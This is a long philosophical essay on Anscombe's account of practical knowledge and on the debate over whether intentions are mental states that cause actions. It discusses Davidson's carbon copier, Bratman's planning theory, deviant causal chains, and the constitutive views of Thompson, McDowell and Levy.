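Anscombe supplied it in section 45, after twelve sections on practical reasoning. Practical reasoning starts from something a person wants, works out how to get it, and ends in an action. For instance, a cook who wants a soufflé for breakfast needs eggs, so she cracks one. Anscombe did not think that people have to go through such steps in their heads. The reasoning sets out the order of means and ends in the action itself.

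Anscombe's example in section 45 is a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He can't see the site and gets no reports, so he has to imagine every stage, which Anscombe admits would take superhuman imagination. Özaltun explains that he needs it because at each point he must decide what to do next with this building, given how far it has got. Someone who merely talks about houses can mention the roof before the foundations, but the director can't order the roof first. He is the one building the house, even though the workmen lay the bricks, because he decides what they are laying them for.

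He can therefore say what the house is like, for example that the staircase is to the left of the front door. A visitor could learn the same fact by walking in. Anscombe then raises the objection that he can say only "The staircase is on the left if the workmen have obeyed me." She answers with an example in which she wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She asks whether she should have added "if my intention is getting executed" when she said what she was writing.

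It would be odd to add it, but people depend on many conditions that they don't state. A witness does not say "if my eyes aren't deceiving me", and we accept her statement without the rider because eyes are reliable. The director seems to need reliable workmen in the same way. If they usually ignored half his orders, he would be rash to say where the staircase is, even on a day when they had done everything he asked. Özaltun replies that the director still differs from a man who imagines a house and happens to be right, since the director's orders made the house as it is. That is true, and it gives him a claim to knowledge that the other man lacks, but only when his orders generally work. Anscombe partly allows for this in section 48, where she says that it must be rare for people not to be doing what they think they are doing, at least under the more immediate descriptions of their actions.

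In section 45 Anscombe writes that her knowledge would have been the same if the chalk had failed and no words had appeared. Commentators disagree about this sentence. Chen (2021), in *The Content of Practical Knowledge*, accepts it at face value and holds that practical knowledge is present even if the agent fails to carry out her intention, and that its content is "I am X-ing". Özaltun argues that Anscombe is voicing an opponent's thought, as Wittgenstein often did, and that she then makes fun of it by saying that this would be a funny sort of knowledge. Özaltun also quotes McDowell, who insists that a statement can express practical knowledge only if it is true in the ordinary way.

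McDowell and Özaltun have the stronger case, at least philosophically. Nobody knows that she is writing on a blackboard when nothing is appearing on it. The text also supports them, since Anscombe says outright that the pumping man's statement is not true if the water is escaping. Still, the sentence that Chen defends is partly right. Whether or not the chalk works, the writer has the same plan and moves her hand in the same way, and she may be equally sure of what she is doing. Someone who holds the inner-state view will say that the intention is what the two cases have in common.

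Anscombe saw the attraction of that move, which tempted the American psychologist William James to say that the real object of willing is only an idea, since an idea comes into being even when the chalk doesn't work. She points out that people can occasionally make something so just by saying it. If you admire something of mine and I say "It's yours!", it is yours. But that works only because property is a matter of convention, and opening a window takes more than speaking.

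### In what sense a cause?

In section 48 Anscombe adopts Thomas Aquinas's description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". She contrasts it with speculative knowledge, which comes from the things known, as the detective's knowledge comes from what the shopper buys. Aquinas used the idea mainly to explain how God knows the created world. In his view, creatures exist only through God's knowing them, so God does not find out about them by looking at them. Schwenkler cites Aquinas's more modest example of an architect, who knows the house before it exists, whereas other people learn about it from the house itself once it is there.

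Thomas Hobbes explained voluntary movement by earlier events. On his account, a thought comes first, and small motions inside the body lead to the visible motions of walking or speaking. Anscombe uses "cause" differently here. If she meant an earlier event that produces the action, practical knowledge would just be another inner item that comes before it.

Many of Anscombe's readers think she meant something closer to what Aristotle called a formal cause, which is whatever makes some material the kind of thing it is. The meaning of the words on the blackboard does not move the chalk, but without it there would be only white marks and no sentence to ask about. Anscombe makes this comparison herself in section 46, where she says that we do not first pick out certain human movements and then discover that the question "Why?" applies to them, any more than we first pick out sentences and then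 discover that they mean something.

In Schwenkler's example, a woman called Vashti is cracking an egg on the side of a bowl to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Without her knowledge of what she is doing, her movements would not settle what she is making, since someone could move in exactly the same way while making an omelette, or lunch. Nor would anything make cracking the egg a means to making the soufflé. The previous section described the order of means and ends as the form of an action. The claim here is that an action has this order because the agent understands what she is doing in that way. Frey (2023) goes further and says that Vashti's knowledge of what she is doing is the same as her knowledge of the supposed good of doing it. According to *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, readers misunderstand the phrase from Aquinas because they read it in light of the causal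 theory of action, which Anscombe rejected.

But a formal cause alone is not enough, as an example from early in *Intention* shows. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that say "Now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way" while the wind blows them about. Even if their remarks always turned out right and even described means and ends, the leaves wouldn't be doing anything, because they would have moved in the same way without their thoughts. An agent's knowledge must affect how she moves, as well as how we may describe her movements.

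Schwenkler fills this gap with Aquinas's list of several respects in which knowledge can be practical. One is that the knower is able to bring the thing about, which the leaves cannot do. Another is that she considers it as something to make or do. The most important is that she thinks of it in order to get it done. Anscombe's example of someone who lacks this is a person who slides down a bank after a push and, finding that she enjoys it, lets it happen. She knows that she is sliding and may well be able to stop, but she isn't using that knowledge to keep herself going. Vashti does use her knowledge to get the thing done, so if she sees a piece of shell in the bowl, she fishes it out.

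In *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter of his 2019 commentary on *Intention*, Schwenkler concludes that Anscombe meant practical knowledge to be both the formal cause of an action and its efficient cause, the everyday kind that brings about a change. This is surely right about the leaves, but it brings her closer to opponents such as Bratman, who also thinks that a person's intention guides their movements as they act. The remaining differences are that, for Anscombe, practical knowledge lasts as long as the action and is knowledge of the action itself, so we cannot first describe the action and then ask whether knowledge caused it. In his 2015 paper, Schwenkler leaves open whether dispositions to behave could fully explain this sort of guidance. If they could, much of the disagreement would be about which explanation is more basic.

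### With eyes open

If knowledge is practical because of how a person uses it, it is no longer clear why she must have it without observation. Anscombe kept this requirement and said that observation is merely an aid. A writer's eyes help her keep her lines straight and stay on the paper, but she can do the essential thing, writing such-and-such, with her eyes shut. Li objects that the writer can still feel the pen and the paper. If she lost every sense, it is doubtful whether she could write at all.

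Li distinguishes several roles that observation might play. It might make an action possible, as light makes reading possible, which Anscombe accepted. It might serve as evidence from which the agent works out what she is doing. Anscombe denied this, and Li agrees, because an agent who relied on such evidence would be like the detective following himself about. But Li thinks observation may also be part of practical knowledge. This idea comes from Adrian Haddock, who argued in 2024 that an agent doing something to an object has a single piece of knowledge about both herself and the object. Li adds Jean-Paul Sartre's descriptions of how the world looks to someone busy with it. For example, a writer sees the blank part of the line as room for the next word and the edge of the page as a barrier.

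These descriptions convincingly capture what it is like to write, and they support the claim that seeing is part of the acting. Li also claims that seeing is part of the agent's *knowledge* of her action, but this further step relies mostly on accepting Haddock's view as a premise. Schwenkler argues more directly for a similar conclusion. God, as Aquinas conceives him, makes the whole of a thing, whereas people can only reshape existing material, so they have to find out how it is behaving and keep adjusting what they do. The painter sees that the wall is turning yellow, and if it weren't, he would change the paint. His knowledge depends partly on what he sees, but it is still practical because he uses it to get the wall painted.

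This seems right about the wall, but it abandons Anscombe's original claim. "Without observation" now means something like "not as a spectator", which is much weaker than what she said about the bent knee.

In *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009), Sarah Paul agrees that we know what we are doing without observation but denies that intentions are a kind of knowledge or belief. She treats them as evidence. The woman at the window is aware of her intention to open it and infers from this that she is opening it. This simple explanation suits the inner-state view, but it puts the woman in much the same position toward her own action as toward that of a friend whose habits she knows well. If the friend surprises her, she corrects her prediction, whereas if she finds that she has opened the wrong window, she goes and opens the right one. Paul can reply that the intention explains why she goes to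 the other window and the inference explains how she knew what she was doing. But then her knowledge of what she is doing plays no part in her doing it, which is the view Anscombe rejected.

### Ten carbon copies

The best-known objection to Anscombe comes from Davidson's essay "Intending". Davidson imagines pressing hard as he writes on a page, with carbon paper between the sheets beneath it, intending to produce ten legible copies. He does not know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. Yet if he *is* producing ten legible copies, he says, he is certainly doing it intentionally. On the usual assumption that knowing something involves believing it, he is then doing something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it.

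The case is awkward for Anscombe because the man making copies passes her test with the question "Why?" but lacks the practical knowledge that she thought went with passing it. Asked why he is making ten copies, he can say that the committee has ten members, and he does not reply that he wasn't aware of making copies. If people can act intentionally without practical knowledge, that knowledge can't be what makes every intentional action intentional.

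Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, reports that philosophers have almost universally rejected Anscombe's claim because of this example. Kneer, who hopes to save Anscombe's account, thinks an even stronger objection is that while someone is acting, there is no fact yet about whether she will succeed. Her belief that she will succeed is therefore not yet true, so it cannot be knowledge.

Michael Thompson, a leading defender of Anscombe's claim, bases his answer on the difference between "is doing" and "has done". Özaltun quotes his remark that practical knowledge exists only while there is more of the action to come. In McDowell's *Some Remarks on Intention in Action* (2011), a woman is halfway across the street when a bus knocks her down. She was crossing the street, although she never reached the other side. So while she was walking she could know that she was crossing, because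 this was already true, whether or not she would get across. This answers Kneer's objection, which concerns knowledge of eventual success.

It also accounts for some carbon copiers. Suppose the man means to check the sheets when he has finished and go over any faint ones again. Then he is making ten copies all along, much as someone on the first step of a long staircase is going up to the attic. He knows this, even though he doubts that the first attempt will do. But suppose he has only one chance, because he must seal the bundle unopened. Then he doesn't know whether the pressure of his pen is reaching the tenth sheet, so his doubt is about what is happening now. Schwenkler points out that we can't stretch "is making" to cover every failure, because Anscombe herself said that the man who presses Button B is not doing what he says he is doing.

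One could instead deny that the man with only one chance makes the ten copies intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2022) attribute this reply to Thompson and to Will Small and Ben Wolfson. It has some force, since a woman who buys a lottery ticket in order to win, and does win, has not won intentionally, because too much was outside her control. If the man's success is mostly luck, we should say the same about him. Shepherd and Carter agree that Davidson's example is open to this reply, and they offer a new case to avoid it.

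Everyday examples of skill support the same conclusion. When a basketball player who makes six free throws in ten gets the ball in, she has scored on purpose, because she was aiming at the basket and her skill explains why the ball went in. Yet she could not have known, as the ball left her hand, that this throw would score. People can evidently do things intentionally at a success rate far too low for knowledge. So we can deny that the copier acts intentionally only if his success is a fluke, and Davidson can stipulate that the man is fairly good at making copies.

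Another reply uses Anscombe's point that an action is intentional under a description. The copier does not know that he is making ten legible copies, but he knows that he is writing and pressing hard. The basketball player knows that she is shooting at the basket. It is very plausible that whenever someone acts intentionally, she knows what she is doing under *some* description, and the carbon copies are not a counterexample to this. Davidson could probably accept it too, although Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, notes that on the standard interpretation he did not think acting requires any distinctive awareness.

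But this is not what Anscombe claimed. She used the agent's knowledge to decide which descriptions of an action are intentional. The man at the pump poisons the household intentionally only if he knows that he is doing so. If "making ten copies" can be an intentional description without the agent's knowing that he is doing it, then something other than knowledge makes it intentional. The natural candidate is his aim, which a believer in the inner-state view will say is a state of mind.

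Kieran Setiya has tried to state a weaker principle that is consistent with all such examples. Roughly, if someone is doing something intentionally, then she believes that she is doing it, or is at least more confident of it than she would otherwise be, or else she is doing it by doing other things of which this is true. The copier satisfies this principle because he makes the copies by pressing hard, and he believes that he is pressing hard. The principle is hard to fault as a generalization about agents, but it doesn't explain why intentional action and belief go together. Moreover, a rise in confidence is not knowledge, and it could hardly give an action its form. Schwenkler counts Setiya among the philosophers who have tried to combine practical knowledge with an explanation of action in terms of beliefs and desires.

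Some philosophers, including Thompson and Small, still defend the original claim without qualification, and *What is the moral of Davidson's carbon copier?* argues that it is worth keeping. But none of the replies shows that the man with only one chance, if he is reasonably skilled, knows what he is doing under the description that matters. Schwenkler draws the conclusion Anscombe resisted: a person can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it, and can be mistaken about what she is intentionally doing.

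He keeps the role that Anscombe gave to practical thought. The copier thinks of his pressing as a way to make ten copies, and this is why he presses so hard and doesn't stop to admire his handwriting. His conception of what he is doing organizes the whole performance, whether or not it amounts to knowledge. It amounts to knowledge when things go well and he has good enough control. This weaker position fits the carbon copies and the basketball player, and it still explains why a shopper with margarine in his basket goes back to the shelf.

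Replacing knowledge with a conception that may be false also deprives Anscombe's followers of an argument. Knowledge that a window is opening can't be wholly inside a person's head, because nobody has it unless the window is opening. A conception that may be false is much easier to think of as a mental state. To keep it in the action, they have to rely on the comparison with words on a blackboard, and say that without the man's conception there would be ink on eleven sheets of paper but he would not be making ten copies.

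## Why do many philosophers still treat intentions as states that cause actions?

Most philosophers of action hold that an intention is a mental state and that it causes what the agent does. According to the 2016 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, virtually all work since the late 1970s had treated intending to do something later as a state in its own right. The 2022 revision changes "virtually all" to "the majority" and discusses a revival of Anscombe's approach. Defenders of the causal view rely mainly on two arguments that Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, one from 1963 about the word "because" and one from 1978 about people who intend to do something and never start.

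### What "because" adds

In 1963 many philosophers under Wittgenstein's influence thought that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, and that causes play no part in the explanation. Davidson listed Anscombe among them, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* she did not clearly hold the view he was attacking. Davidson agreed that a reason lets us see what the agent saw in the action. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. The attitude can be a moral principle or a sudden urge, and it need not be a considered judgment. A man may have a lifelong desire to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

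A man who exercises may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet exercise only because he likes the company at the gym. His desire and belief give him a reason to exercise, but he is not exercising for that reason. According to Davidson, when we say that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, we add that the desire and the belief cause him to exercise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a neater example. Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he thinks he can get there. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but the example stipulates that he went only for the haircut. If reasons explained actions only by making sense of them, both desires would explain his going equally well.

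The philosopher A. I. Melden hoped that the wider setting of an action would show the reason for which someone did it. In his example, a driver coming to a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it. When he raises his arm in this setting, he signals. Davidson replied that the setting gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but does not show that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend.

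Davidson's argument for a causal account is a challenge more than a proof. He said the best argument for such an account was that, unless someone had a satisfactory alternative, it alone promised to explain the connection between reasons and actions. He also had to answer several arguments that reasons cannot be causes. Melden claimed that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that wanting to signal is not logically distinct from signalling. Davidson replied that whether a cause and its effect are logically connected depends on how we describe them. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause.

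His answer also weakens one argument for the constitutive view. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so we can't say what a sunburn is without mentioning the sun, yet the sun and the burn are separate things. Similarly, even if someone opens a window on purpose only when they have an intention, the intention may still be a separate thing that caused the window to open.

Other critics objected that causes require laws, and that there is no law that people who want to lose weight will exercise. Davidson held that when one event causes another, some law covers them under some description, but that description may be a physical one we do not know. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law about newspaper pages.

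Another objection to treating reasons as causes was that people know their own reasons without evidence, whereas we need evidence to know causes. Davidson pointed out that people can be wrong about their reasons. A man who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. Such a mistake is hard to understand if a reason is whatever the agent would sincerely offer in answer to "Why?".

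Some philosophers try to meet Davidson's challenge by appealing to purposes instead of causes. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. On this view, she is eating it for her health if she would have eaten it even if it had been bland, and would have left it if it had been bad for her. We could often find out her purpose this way, but this can't be what having the purpose consists in. Suppose Mary would have eaten the asparagus for its taste if it hadn't been healthy. She might still be eating it for her health, even though she would have eaten it either way.

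So Davidson was right that when a person has several reasons to act, something must make it true that she acted for one and not another. It is less clear that he showed anything about intentions, which in 1963 he did not yet count as states.

### Intending without starting

Davidson gave up that view in "Intending", the paper that also contains the carbon copier. He imagines someone who intends to build a squirrel house but may not have deliberated about it or decided on it, and who may never do anything with the intention of getting it built. Davidson called this pure intending. When a man nails two boards together, we can treat talk of his intention as a fuller description of the nailing, but in pure intending there is no action to describe. The intention must therefore be a state, a disposition or an attitude of some sort.

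Davidson then extended this conclusion to ordinary action. If such a state exists when nothing happens, there is no reason to deny that the same kind of state is present when the man does pick up his hammer. When I write the word "action", for example, I already intend to write the "c" while I am writing the "a", and my attitude to the rest of the word is almost the same as it was just before I began. Almost everything people do takes time, so almost every action includes an intention to do what remains.

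Davidson once assumed that acting with an intention was the basic notion and that intending would be easy to explain in terms of it. He later wrote that intending turned out to be the hardest of Anscombe's three uses of "intention" to explain, and that the other two seemed to depend on it.

He then had to say what kind of state an intention is. It is not a promise to oneself, because someone who changes his mind doesn't owe himself an apology. It is also not a belief that one will act. A sailor intends to reef the mainsail because a squall is coming and capsizing would be bad. Those are good reasons to reef the sail, but they are not in themselves evidence that she will. An intention is not simply a desire either, since I may want to go to London next week but not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things I want more.

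Davidson concluded that an intention is a kind of judgment. Someone who wants something sweet holds that eating this sweet would be good in so far as it is sweet. If the sweet is also poisonous, eating it would be bad in that respect. Someone who intends to eat it judges outright that eating it would be desirable, given everything they believe about how things will go.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Bratman's objection to treating an intention as a judgment about which option is better. People often have to choose between options that they think equally good. If an intention is the judgment that one option is better than the rest, they can't intend either. If it is only the judgment that an option is no worse than the rest, they can intend both, even when they know that they can't do both. The view also has trouble with a smoker who concludes that it would be better to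 stop but decides to carry on. Davidson offered an explanation of such cases, but few philosophers have accepted it.

### Bratman's plans

Bratman's own theory, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), starts from what intentions do for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Poughkeepsie and one in Daytona Beach when they seem equally attractive. You could go on weighing them for ever, but forming the intention to go to Daytona Beach settles it. The intention then helps you to coordinate other things. You have to decide how long to stay, and you need a hotel. If a friend invites you to Poughkeepsie for the same week, you have to refuse or change your plans.

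A desire does not work like this. You can rationally want to visit both places in the same week even if you know that it is impossible, but you can't rationally intend to. If you intend to go and believe that you must book a room, you have to intend to book one or give up the trip. Your intention should also be fairly stable, since a plan that you reconsidered every hour would be no use to you or anyone relying on you. Bratman thinks that creatures with limited time and attention need states that work this way, because we often cannot deliberate well at the moment of action and have to fit what we do now to what we and other people will do later.

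This is the inner-state view in its most persuasive form. It doesn't require an intention to be a conscious episode, and it explains how an intention can last all morning while the person thinks about other things. It also easily accounts for the squirrel house example. The man who means to build one will not give away his boards, and if he believes that he needs a saw, he is under some pressure to plan on getting one. According to Bratman, if he still has the intention when the time for action comes, it will control what he does.

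But not every intentional action needs a plan. For example, you might catch a ball that someone flings across your path. Bratman suggested that you might then be acting on a general policy of protecting yourself from flying objects. Levy (2021), in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, objects that this can't explain the first time a person catches a flying object, because nobody has a policy for entirely new circumstances.

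Bratman's video game example raises a further problem. You can shoot at two targets at once, but the game ends as soon as you hit either. You sensibly shoot at both. If you hit the left-hand target, you hit it intentionally. If this means that you intended to hit it, you must have intended to hit the right-hand one too, and you had two intentions that you knew you could not both carry out. Since shooting at both was not irrational, Bratman concluded that you did not strictly intend to hit either target, but had a "guiding desire" to hit each. So you can do something intentionally without intending to do it.

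Levy rightly regards this as a serious concession. Bratman even allows that creatures with no plans could act intentionally on their desires. If so, he has explained what an intention for the future is and why people are much better off having such intentions, but not what makes an action intentional. Someone could accept nearly everything in Bratman's theory and still agree with Anscombe about the woman opening the window.

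### Searle's two kinds of intention

Searle's distinction between prior intentions and intentions in action is meant to cover unplanned cases. *McDowell on action and intention #1*, a 2017 commentary, quotes his claim that every intentional action has an intention in action, but only some have a prior intention. The person who catches the ball has an intention in action but no prior intention.

Searle also tried to explain how an intention must be related to what it brings about. If I intend to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas and succeed, I have not performed the intentional action of weighing 160 pounds. According to *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, he concluded from this example that an intention must bring about its object in a special way, which requires, in part, that the intention refer to itself. My intention to raise my arm is satisfied only if my arm goes up because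 of that intention. If a friend lifts it for me, my intention is not satisfied. Proust (2012), in *Action*, notes that Searle thought perception and memory had the same structure. On this view, I remember a flood only if the flood itself caused my memory.

It is less obvious that intentions in action exist. When you catch a ball, your nervous system tracks the ball's speed and the position of your hand, but Levy points out that this happens well below the level at which people have intentions. Searle can reply that an intention in action need not be conscious. But then the main reason to believe in it is that the causal theory of action requires a cause even for unplanned actions.

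### The climber who lets go

According to the causal theory of action, a movement is an intentional action because suitable mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like one that Davidson published in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally, even though his want and belief were suitable and caused the same movement he would have made if he had acted on them.

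Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Replacing the climber's desire with an intention doesn't solve the problem. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, but the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. Searle suggested that intentions refer to themselves, so that the man intends to shake because of that very intention. This doesn't solve the problem either, since the intention does cause him to shake.

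In other cases the chain goes wrong outside the body. In an example Davidson borrowed from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, but it would be strange to say that he intentionally killed his victim. David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. This handles the case fairly well, because the man reasoned that the bullet would hit his enemy, and his reasoning did not include a stampede. It is vague how closely events have to match the plan, but so is our judgment about what he did intentionally. If the bullet had bounced off a rock and killed the enemy, people would disagree about whether the killing was intentional.

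Requiring that events match the agent's plan does not exclude the climber's case, because his hand opens, the rope slips and the other man falls, just as would have happened if he had acted on his wish. The problem lies in how his state of mind causes his hand to open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several attempts to exclude such cases.

Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing in between. This rules out cases in which the intention causes the movement through a fit of nerves. But something always comes between them, such as signals in the motor nerves, so we still have to say why those are acceptable when nervousness isn't, which was the original question.

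Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith look at whether the movement is sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to drop his companion would have opened his hand wider if the rope had been sticky, and would have undone the latch if he had found the rope latched to his belt. The unnerved climber's hand would have gone slack in the same way whatever the rope was like. This difference is probably what most of us would look for if we had to decide whether he was guilty. But sensitivity may not be enough. Suppose a surgeon reads the climber's intentions and works the climber's hand from a distance, adjusting the grip to the stickiness of the rope. The movement responds to the right things, but it is far from clear that the climber is the one letting go.

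Harry Frankfurt thought the whole difficulty came from looking at what happens before an action. An agent is in touch with her movements while she is making them, and she can stop or correct them. Kieran Setiya uses this idea to repair the causal theory. When someone does something simple intentionally, her desire to do it both sets her moving and continues to guide what she does towards its object, whereas a fit of nerves does not guide anything. This is the best of the proposals, but, as Frankfurt himself noticed, it has to distinguish guidance by the person from guidance by some mechanism in him. When a man's pupils adjust smoothly to the light, some mechanism is guiding them, but *he* is not. It is hard to draw this distinction without using the notion of acting intentionally. Recent philosophers have turned to cognitive science for help, appealing to attention, detailed motor intentions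 and the pathways that make behaviour flexible. They may well find out how people normally control their movements, but it is unclear whether that would amount to an analysis of intentional action.

Davidson despaired of spelling out how desires and beliefs must cause an action for it to be intentional, but he still thought that they cause it. He hoped to show that we need no mysterious acts of will in addition to desires, beliefs and actions, and he thought he could do this without a definition of intentional action. His position is reasonable, because no one has managed to say exactly how a scene has to cause an experience for someone to be seeing it either, and few people infer that what we see has no effect on our experience.

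Levy instead compares intentional action to knowledge. Philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge as belief plus something else, but each definition has met with counterexamples, and some have concluded that knowledge is basic. Levy suggests that intentional action may be basic too, and that "the right way" is simply the way things happen when someone acts intentionally. This may be true, but it would not follow that intentions cause nothing. The constitutive view has a similar problem, because Schwenkler too relies on a notion of guidance when he explains what Wittgenstein's wind-blown leaves lack.

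### Is intending already a kind of doing?

Michael Thompson's alternative, in *Life and Action* (2008), begins with the way people usually explain what they are doing. Someone asked why she is breaking eggs might answer, "I'm making an omelette." Her answer explains one action by another, without mentioning a desire or an intention. Causal theorists treat such answers as shorthand for "because I want to make an omelette". Thompson thinks that explanations citing desires instead presuppose explanations citing actions. He compares causal theorists to someone who insists that every act of barter is really two purchases with the debts cancelled. Buying and selling presuppose a way of life in which people exchange things, and barter is the simplest example of such exchange.

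Davidson had said that if reasons explain actions by a pattern other than cause and effect, someone must identify the pattern. Thompson answers that it is the relation between a part and a larger action in progress. Larry's walk to the barber's was part of getting a haircut, not part of buying a soda. A causal theorist will ask what made it so, since the first hundred yards would have been the same if he had been going to buy a soda. Thompson can point to what Larry does when he arrives, and to what he would have done if he had found the barber ill. The causal theorist will reply that those facts also need explaining, and that something in Larry's head explains them. Thompson has identified a pattern, but he hasn't shown that it can explain actions without relying on causes.

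He extends the account to intention by applying his distinction between "is doing" and "has done" even to the most extreme case. On his view, a cook who intends to make an omelette is already on the way to making one, even if the cook has got nowhere yet. Intending is a form of being in progress, and because it isn't static, he concludes that it isn't a mental state.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the view that intending is being on the way to doing something accounts for two facts that otherwise look like coincidences. The first is that what we intend is always to do something. "I intend to go home" is hard to turn into a sentence of the form "I intend that...". "I intend that I will be going home" sounds as if I don't mind whether I get there, and "I intend that I will have got home" sounds as if I don't mind being carried there. The second is that "He is breaking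 eggs because he is making an omelette" seems to imply "He is breaking eggs because he intends to make an omelette".

In "Anscombe on Expression of Intention" (2009), Richard Moran and Martin Stone reach a similar view by starting, as Anscombe did, from expressions of intention. We say "I'm visiting the zoo next Thursday" as readily as "I'm visiting the zoo". On their account, both sentences describe an action, the first at a very early stage. Anscombe denied a sharp line between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it" when someone gives them as answers to "Why?".

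A test case for this view is the woman who means to open the window after lunch and dies at noon. She intended to open it, but was she already on the way to opening it? Someone who intends to go to the zoo has usually taken some small step, such as keeping Thursday free. But the intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires no preparation. Levy describes an academic who intends to go on sabbatical in three years' time, has no idea how to arrange it and has put off finding out. Will Small, who defends a view like Thompson's, holds that a person who intends to do something must at least know how she can do it. Levy's academic has an intention, though a minimal one, without knowing this.

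Thompson's followers can still insist that she has begun, in a minimal sense. But this minimal progress seems to consist only in the fact that she will make the arrangements when the time comes, unless she forgets, changes her mind or is stopped. That is very much what Bratman means by a state of intending.

The linguistic evidence does not change this. We also say "The train is leaving at six tomorrow" when the train has not started to leave. We seem to talk about the future this way when something is settled, and Bratman thinks the purpose of intentions is to settle things.

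Thompson's view has trouble even with people who have already started acting. A man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. If he is no longer walking home by the shortest route, he intends something he isn't on the way to doing. If he still is, he is on the way to doing something that has become impossible, and it is hard to see what directs his steps at it other than his intention. Some intentions also aren't directed at a single action. I may intend not to be hit by a car, or to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio.

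Douglas Lavin's paper "Action as a form of temporal unity" (2015) is about action under way, where the constitutive view is stronger. Lavin opposes analysing an action into an event and its psychological causes. Davidson's examples encourage that analysis because they are mostly things like flipping a switch, which are over almost as soon as they begin. Making an omelette, by contrast, has phases. The cook breaks the eggs, beats them and pours them into the pan, and what makes these phases of one action is her understanding of them as such while she is doing them, rather than a cause that came before them. This fits Frankfurt's complaint about looking only at what comes before, and it lets us say that the climber's loosening grip is not a phase of anything he is doing. Lavin does not explain in other terms what it is to be a phase of an action, and he does not think we should expect such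 an explanation. But his account cannot help with the woman who dies at noon, because her opening of the window had no phases for her understanding to unite.

### The caterpillar and the butterfly

McDowell gives a better account than Searle of the woman on the kerb. Searle thinks she has new intentions once the light turns green, but McDowell thinks she has one intention throughout, which takes on a new shape. He compares it to knowledge. Someone who knows that the light is turning green can later express the same knowledge by saying that it turned green a while ago, if she has kept track of the time. Similarly, an intention to cross when the light changes becomes an intention in action when the woman sees that it has changed.

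McDowell's version is simpler than Searle's. The British philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy had objected to Searle that the woman crossing the street intends, at every point, to continue from where she is. Searle accepted this, so he had to add a shrinking remnant of her prior intention to the intentions in action that move her legs. For McDowell, she has one intention throughout, and the remnant is the part she has not yet carried out. Searle's intentions to move one's limbs are doubtful anyway, because people who can walk perfectly well do not know what their hips and knees are doing at each step. McDowell goes further and says that an intention in action is the action itself, under a description that brings out its psychological side, rather than a component of the action.

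McDowell calls an intention that has not yet been acted on a "potential action biding its time", and says that it stands to the action as a caterpillar stands to a butterfly. On this view, the woman's intention to open the window was like a caterpillar that died before it could change. This is the constitutive side's most convincing account of her case, because McDowell can admit that something was there all morning and explain what it was by what it would have become. It also blocks Davidson's step from pure intending to ordinary action, because if the intention becomes the action, we should not expect to find it as a separate state alongside the action.

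The comparison also helps those who think intentions are states that cause actions. A caterpillar is real and exists before the butterfly, and facts about it help to explain why a butterfly appears later. McDowell warns us not to think of intentions as self-standing items, but the woman's intention at eleven o'clock was still something about her rather than an action. It would have led her to get up after lunch, and it might have stopped her agreeing to go out. Bratman could accept all of this and disagree with McDowell only about what happens after lunch. Bratman thinks the intention then controls the action, whereas McDowell thinks it becomes the action.

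### Positions in between

Levy rejects both Bratman's view and Thompson's. On his account, to act with the intention of doing something is either to do it intentionally or to make some kind of failed attempt at it, and the two cases share no mental state. He models this on a theory of perception on which seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, even if the person can't tell them apart. Opponents will bring up a blindfolded man who doesn't know that his arm has become paralysed. He does what he always does to raise it and is surprised to find that it hasn't moved, so surely he had the same intention as a healthy man. Levy replies that an intention is defined by its function rather than by how it feels, and that a successful action differs in function from a failure. This reply is not decisive, because a fire alarm with a cut wire still has the same function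 as other alarms, which is why we call it broken when it fails to work. Levy also applies his view to intentions for the future, but it fits them less easily, since the woman who died at noon had neither succeeded nor failed at opening the window.

Another intermediate position holds that an intention is a mental state, but one that depends on action for its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an intention could be a representation whose job is to guide the very thing it represents. It could then only represent something a person could guide, which has to be something that can be under way and reach completion. This would explain, as well as Thompson's theory does, why we always intend *to do* things. An intention would be like a recipe in this respect. A recipe exists on its card whether or not anyone cooks from it, so it is separate from any dish, but nobody could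 say what makes it a recipe, or which recipe it is, without mentioning cooking.

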